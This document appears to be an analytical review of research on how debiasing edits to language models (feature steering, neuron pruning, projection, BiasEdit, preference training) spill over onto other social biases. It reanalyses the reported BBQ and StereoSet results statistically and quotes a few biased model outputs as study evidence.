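Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined 29 sparse autoencoder features related to social bias and politics. The researchers added a multiple of each feature's direction to the residual stream rather than setting the feature to zero. They focused on multiples from −5 to 5, a range in which the model's general knowledge stayed largely intact.

One feature was active in discussions of gender bias. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased the BBQ score for gender bias by 10% and the score for age bias by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active in text about age. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature for immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points. Spillover could also reduce bias, as raising either of two features, one for neutrality and one for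 considering multiple perspectives, tended to lower it in all nine BBQ categories.

The smaller effects are uncertain, because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question and the scores fluctuated even with almost no steering. In a limited comparison on the political questions, prompts had off-target effects similar to those of steering. Anthropic concluded that the texts that activate a feature do not reliably predict its effect on the output. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) has since found that other statistics can partly predict such side effects, but the best predictors differ from model to model.

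### Choosing neurons without regard to direction

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, looked for bias neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Salamandra-2B, a model with much Spanish in its training data. They used pairs of prompts such as "The Christian was applying for the job. The interviewer thought" and the same text with "Muslim". For each MLP neuron, they averaged the activation *a* over the tokens of each prompt and took the absolute difference:

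$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left|\bar{a}^{(1)}_p - \bar{a}^{(2)}_p\right|$$

Here *P* is the set of pairs for one attribute. They then zeroed the weights of the highest-scoring neurons, between 1 and 40 at a time.

The score measures how strongly a neuron reacts when the word changes, but not how that reaction affects the answer. Suppose two neurons each have an average activation of 0.8 for "Muslim" and 0.2 for "Christian", so both score 0.6. The first neuron's outgoing weights make a stereotyped answer more likely, and the second's make it less likely. Zeroing the first reduces the bias, zeroing the second increases it, and zeroing both may change little.

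The table gives the results for religion on BBQ. Positive scores mean that the model's answers lean toward the stereotype.

| Model | Religion neurons zeroed | Bias, ambiguous questions | Bias, disambiguated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
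| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, zeroing five neurons lowered the religious bias score on ambiguous questions and raised the other score, while zeroing 40 raised both. The five-neuron edit also raised the model's ambiguous score across all BBQ categories, from 1.70% to 2.15%. Because religious bias on ambiguous questions fell, bias in other categories must have risen.

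Zeroing 20 neurons in the larger model reversed the sign of the disambiguated score. Martra and colleagues treat this as an uncontrolled overcorrection because their method ignores direction. But both scores moved closer to zero, so by the usual standard this was the most successful edit in the table.

The models' text also changed in both directions. After "A Black man was walking at night as a police officer approached", the original 1B model continued with "I'm going to shoot you". With five race neurons zeroed, it wrote "I'm going to have to search you". The same edit made another continuation worse. Given a prompt about a Latino family moving into a neighbourhood, the original model wrote a muddled sentence about whether they were Mexican, while the edited model wrote that the neighbours "hate them" on learning they were not white. The researchers picked these examples to show the range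 of effects, so the examples don't show how common each effect is.

Martra and colleagues propose fixing the method with a signed score, computed from pairs in which one prompt is known to produce the biased response. But the sign of the activation difference would not be enough, because both neurons in the example above respond more to "Muslim" and only their outgoing weights distinguish them. Gradient attribution accounts for those weights. Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, used it to find BERT neurons that make a stereotyped group a more likely answer, and report that suppressing those neurons markedly reduced stereotyped associations.

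### What the model kept

Llama-3.2-1B kept an average of 99.5% of its original performance across five general tests and four edits. The lowest single result was 97.9%, on a test of scientific reasoning. Martra and colleagues conclude from these results that bias and general ability depend on separable circuits.

The evidence is weaker than that average suggests. The general tests did not cover the 40-neuron edit or the religion edit that reversed a score in the larger model. Removing almost any 20 neurons from a model with 131,072 MLP neurons would probably also do little harm, since Veloso and Schütze zeroed 50 random neurons in a larger Llama model and saw no change. A comparison with random neurons would show whether the chosen ones are unusually safe to remove. An edit to religion neurons seems most likely to damage legitimate knowledge about religion. One of the five tests, MMLU, includes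 world religions among its 57 subjects, but a loss in one subject would barely change the overall score.

### How many answers changed

To judge whether these shifts exceed noise, it helps to turn the scores back into answers. With *S* stereotyped answers, *O* opposite ones and *N* questions, the BBQ score for ambiguous questions simplifies to

$$\text{score} = \frac{S+O}{N}\left(\frac{S-O}{S+O}\right) = \frac{S-O}{N}$$

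BBQ has 600 ambiguous questions about religion, so a score of 5.33% means that stereotyped answers outnumbered opposite ones by 32, and 3.67% means by 22. Each answer that switches sides changes the difference by 2, so as few as five switches could account for the improvement. The rise in the disambiguated score, from 3.74% to 4.63%, corresponds to two or three switches.

The models answer deterministically, so noise doesn't mean that these answers would change on a second run. It means that other questions about religion, or the removal of other neurons, might have given a different result. If *k* answers switch sides and each is equally likely to go either way, the standard deviation of the change in *S* − *O* is

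$$\text{SD} = 2\sqrt{k}$$

If seven answers switched, six of them away from the stereotype, the difference would fall by 10, as it did here. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, happens by chance about one time in eight. If more answers switched, the same fall would be even more likely to occur by chance. Martra and colleagues don't report how many answers switched or give any significance tests.

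Even the smaller model's original bias is uncertain. It named a person in about 90% of ambiguous questions, or roughly 540 of the 600 about religion. If it had chosen sides at random, the difference would have had a standard deviation of about 23, so a difference of 32 could be due to chance.

The result for the larger model is stronger. The difference fell from 36 to 9, and a fall of 27 would be within two standard deviations only if at least 46 answers had switched. That many could have switched, because this model also named a person in more than 90% of ambiguous questions, perhaps often with little confidence. This was also the most pronounced result from 20 edits, and the largest of many changes tends to look impressive even when all are random. Many BBQ questions share a template, so answers may also switch in groups, which would make chance shifts larger than the formula implies.

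The spillover in the Spanish tests has the same problem. Zeroing five age neurons in Salamandra moved its ambiguous score for religion from −9.72% to −14.81%, further toward the anti-stereotyped answers. Zeroing 20 moved it from −9.72% to −7.87%, closer to zero. All three scores are consistent with a test of 216 questions. If the test was that size, the first shift amounts to 11 answers and the second to 4.

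### The neuron that seemed not to matter

In Llama-3.2-1B, neuron 166 in layer 15 scored highest for religion, 32% above the next neuron. Yet zeroing it alone changed the overall bias scores by about 0.1 points and left five of nine generated texts identical. Martra and colleagues infer that the rest of the circuit compensated for losing its main node.

The small effect of removing the neuron does not show that other parts of the model compensated, because the neuron's direct effect on the answer was not measured. A neuron can react strongly to "Muslim" while its outgoing weights have almost no influence on the choice between two answers. Removing it would then change little even if nothing compensated. Self-repair is the direct effect minus the total effect, so it cannot be determined from a small total effect alone.

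Self-repair is especially unlikely here because the neuron is in layer 15, the model's last layer. No later neuron or attention head could respond to the edit, and the final normalization could only rescale what remained. The neuron's total effect is therefore nearly the same as its direct effect, and both seem to be small. Other neurons may well have carried the same signal before the edit, but that would be redundancy, which the experiment didn't measure either.

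Such a neuron may have ranked first because the score averages over tokens. A last-layer neuron's output at the word "Muslim" affects only the model's prediction of the next word, because no later layer carries it to the end of the prompt. A neuron could therefore score highly for reacting to the religious word without influencing the answer. This concern applies to much of the method, since 159 of the 200 highest-scoring religion neurons in the English test were in the last layer.

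Martra and colleagues also argue that the neurons regulate bias instead of storing it, because the two overall scores moved in opposite directions in six of the eight edits to the 1B model. If each edit were equally likely to move the scores together or apart, at least six of the eight would move them apart about one time in seven.

### Four methods on ten models

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports the broadest test of spillover. Chand, Baca and Ferrara applied four methods to ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, including Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Each method targeted gender, race, religion and profession bias in turn, for a total of 160 experiments. After each experiment, they measured all four biases on StereoSet, using items in which the model compares sentences that could follow a given one.

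Two of the methods project out a direction that the researchers found from pairs such as "He is" and "She is". A third puts an instruction and examples of unbiased statements before the text. The fourth, BiasEdit, trains small networks to change a model's weights.

| Method | Runs in which the targeted stereotype score fell |
|---|---|
| Projection at the next-to-last layer | 35.0% |
| Projection at the last five layers | 42.5% |
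| Instruction in the prompt | 45.0% |
| BiasEdit at the next-to-last layer | 72.5% |

A method with no systematic effect would lower the score in about half of its runs, so only BiasEdit clearly did better than chance. It also had by far the widest range of results. Chand and colleagues edited the next-to-last layer of every model, regardless of where tracing might have located the bias, so BiasEdit's better result is not evidence that localization helps. BiasEdit also had an advantage over the projections because its editor networks were trained on StereoSet examples, apparently from the same set used for the evaluation.

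The main result uses StereoSet's combined score, which rewards a model for both a balanced stereotype score and the ability to reject nonsense. The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of experiments, and the scores for other biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of comparisons. A combined score also falls when a model becomes less coherent, and coherence declined on average in seven of the ten models, so the 31.5% is not a measure of how often another bias rose.

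The averages suggest that lost coherence was a large part of the problem. Targeting race lowered the combined score for profession by 3.20 points, and targeting profession itself lowered it by 3.16. If bias had moved from race to profession, an edit aimed at profession should have had a different effect.

Some stereotype scores rose while the targeted one fell, and Chand and colleagues describe this as a frequent outcome. Religion showed both the largest harmful spillovers and the largest beneficial ones. Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent religion together with gender, ethnicity and work, but they also note that the test has few items on religion. With 78 items on religion, compared with 976 on race, one changed answer moves the religion score by 1.3 points. Random fluctuations should be about 3.5 times as large for religion as for race, which alone would produce extremes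 in both directions.

### Training on gender without locating anything

For comparison, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained models without targeting a located mechanism. They trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on BBQ questions about gender, using direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to make the better answer in a pair more likely than the worse one. They then tested the models on nine attributes, using a separate set of questions for gender.

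On disambiguated questions, accuracy rose for every attribute in every model. The table shows how accuracy changed on ambiguous questions.

| Attribute | Mistral 7B (points) | Llama 3.1 8B (points) | Qwen 2.5 7B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (separate questions) | +10.8 | +19.8 | +0.6 |
| Race | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |
| Age | +1.9 | +6.4 | +8.4 |
| Religion | +0.9 | +2.4 | +2.8 |
| Disability | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 |
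| Physical appearance | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |

Most of the spillover was beneficial, but accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. This is unlikely to be chance, since the test has 788 ambiguous questions on appearance and all three models declined. Llama also got worse on sexual orientation, by 5.6 points.

Lower accuracy here means that the models more often named a person when they should have said "unknown". It doesn't show whether that person was the one the stereotype suggests. Llama's error rate on appearance rose from 42.4% to 56.7%. Its BBQ bias score would have risen by about a third if the same share of its errors fitted the stereotype as before, but would not have changed if the additional errors were evenly split between fitting the stereotype and going against it.

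The models also became more accurate on disambiguated questions about appearance, by 8.8 to 25.1 points. Perhaps the training made them more likely to name a person in general, which would raise accuracy when the text gives the answer and lower it when it doesn't. That would be a change in how often the models name someone more than a transfer of prejudice from gender to appearance, but it could still harm people the models name on too little evidence.

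Spillover can occur without any change to the model's weights or activations. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) told three models to adopt personalities, such as being more or less agreeable. None of the instructions mentioned a demographic group, yet bias on ambiguous BBQ questions mostly persisted and often grew. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini without a persona scored 0 for race but 23.3 on questions that combined race with social class, which shows that testing one attribute at a time can miss a bias.

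### Biases that share components

One explanation for spillover is that the same neurons or directions affect several biases. Martra and colleagues provide some evidence for this, although they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared the top 1% of neurons for each pair of attributes using the Jaccard index *J*, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. In the Llama models, *J* ranged from about 0.20 to 0.32. They report that at least two thirds of each attribute's neurons are unique to it, but for two lists of equal length, the share of one list that also appears on the other is

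$$\text{shared} = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

By this formula, any two attributes shared 34% to 49% of their top neurons, compared with about 1% expected by chance. In Salamandra, where the age edits changed the religion score, the overlap among the top 0.1% of neurons was 51% to 71%. The age and religion edits may therefore have removed some of the same neurons. Part of the overlap could come from neurons with large activations, which would score highly for any change of word.

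When biases share components, one edit can reduce several of them. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that debiasing only for gender and race also improved scores for nationality, religion, physical appearance and social class. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) strengthened neurons that help a model recognize bias. They found these neurons with questions such as whether it is racial bias to think one race is better at solving problems. Their method scored better than seven others, including BiasEdit, on ambiguous BBQ questions about gender, race and religion in all three models tested. They found no general pattern of one bias rising as another fell, though some individual scores got worse.

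This seems to conflict with the Claude experiment, in which strengthening a feature for discussions of gender bias made the bias worse. The results may differ because Pan and colleagues picked neurons that made the right answer to a question about bias more likely, while Anthropic picked features by the texts in which they were active. Alternatively, strengthening the neurons may have made the models more likely to answer "unknown", which would improve scores on ambiguous questions for every attribute.

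An edit aimed at one bias may also change another because the tests for both share a format. In *CorrSteer* (2025), features chosen to improve answers to disambiguated BBQ questions also raised Gemma-2 2B's score on MMLU, from 52.2% to 54.7%. MMLU is mostly not about demographic groups, but like BBQ it is multiple-choice. To show that two biases share more than a test format, a researcher would have to find the same spillover in another kind of output, such as salaries or written recommendations.

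### Probability that has to go somewhere

Spillover between groups can also occur because probabilities must add up to 1. If an edit lowers the logit of one answer and leaves the other logits unchanged, the other answers become more likely in proportion to their existing probabilities. Suppose a model guessing a worker's race gives White 60%, Black 20%, Hispanic 15% and Asian 5%, and an edit of this kind reduces White to 20%. The other three keep their ratio of 4 to 3 to 1 and divide the remaining 80%, so Black rises to 40%, Hispanic to 30% and Asian to 10%.

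The probabilities are now more even, and a measure based on them would show less bias. But a model that always gives its most likely answer has only replaced one racial assumption with another. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, answers about education similarly became concentrated on the bachelor's degree after an edit. When Hu and colleagues suppressed "Black" strongly enough in Mistral, the model labeled more White patients as Asian.

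This explanation applies only to answers that compete with each other, so it can't account for an edit to gender that changes answers to separate questions about age. In the résumé experiments, the model answers "Yes" or "No" to each candidate separately, so a lower acceptance rate for one group doesn't force another's to rise. If an employer had a fixed number of interviews to fill, the groups would compete, because every interview one group lost would go to another.

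### Damage and noise

An edit that damages a model in general can change every bias score at once. *CogBias* (2026), which aimed to reduce errors of judgment in language models rather than demographic bias, found this effect. Directions computed for one family of errors worked nearly as well on the others, and any large enough disturbance lowered the scores.

General damage to a model should tend to lower its combined score on StereoSet while moving its stereotype score toward the ideal of 50. A model that rejects nonsense 90% of the time and prefers the stereotype 60% of the time has a combined score of 90 × 40 / 50, or 72, while a model that chooses at random gets 50 on all three measures. Damage can therefore explain many of the losses that Chand and colleagues report, but it doesn't readily explain why a stereotype score would move further from 50.

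Comparing an edit with random edits of the same size helps separate a specific effect from damage and noise. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) did this for the targeted bias by repeating its edit 50 times with randomly chosen neurons. The same control would work for spillover onto other biases. If zeroing five random neurons often moves the religion score as much as zeroing five age neurons does, the shift is not evidence of a link between age and religion.
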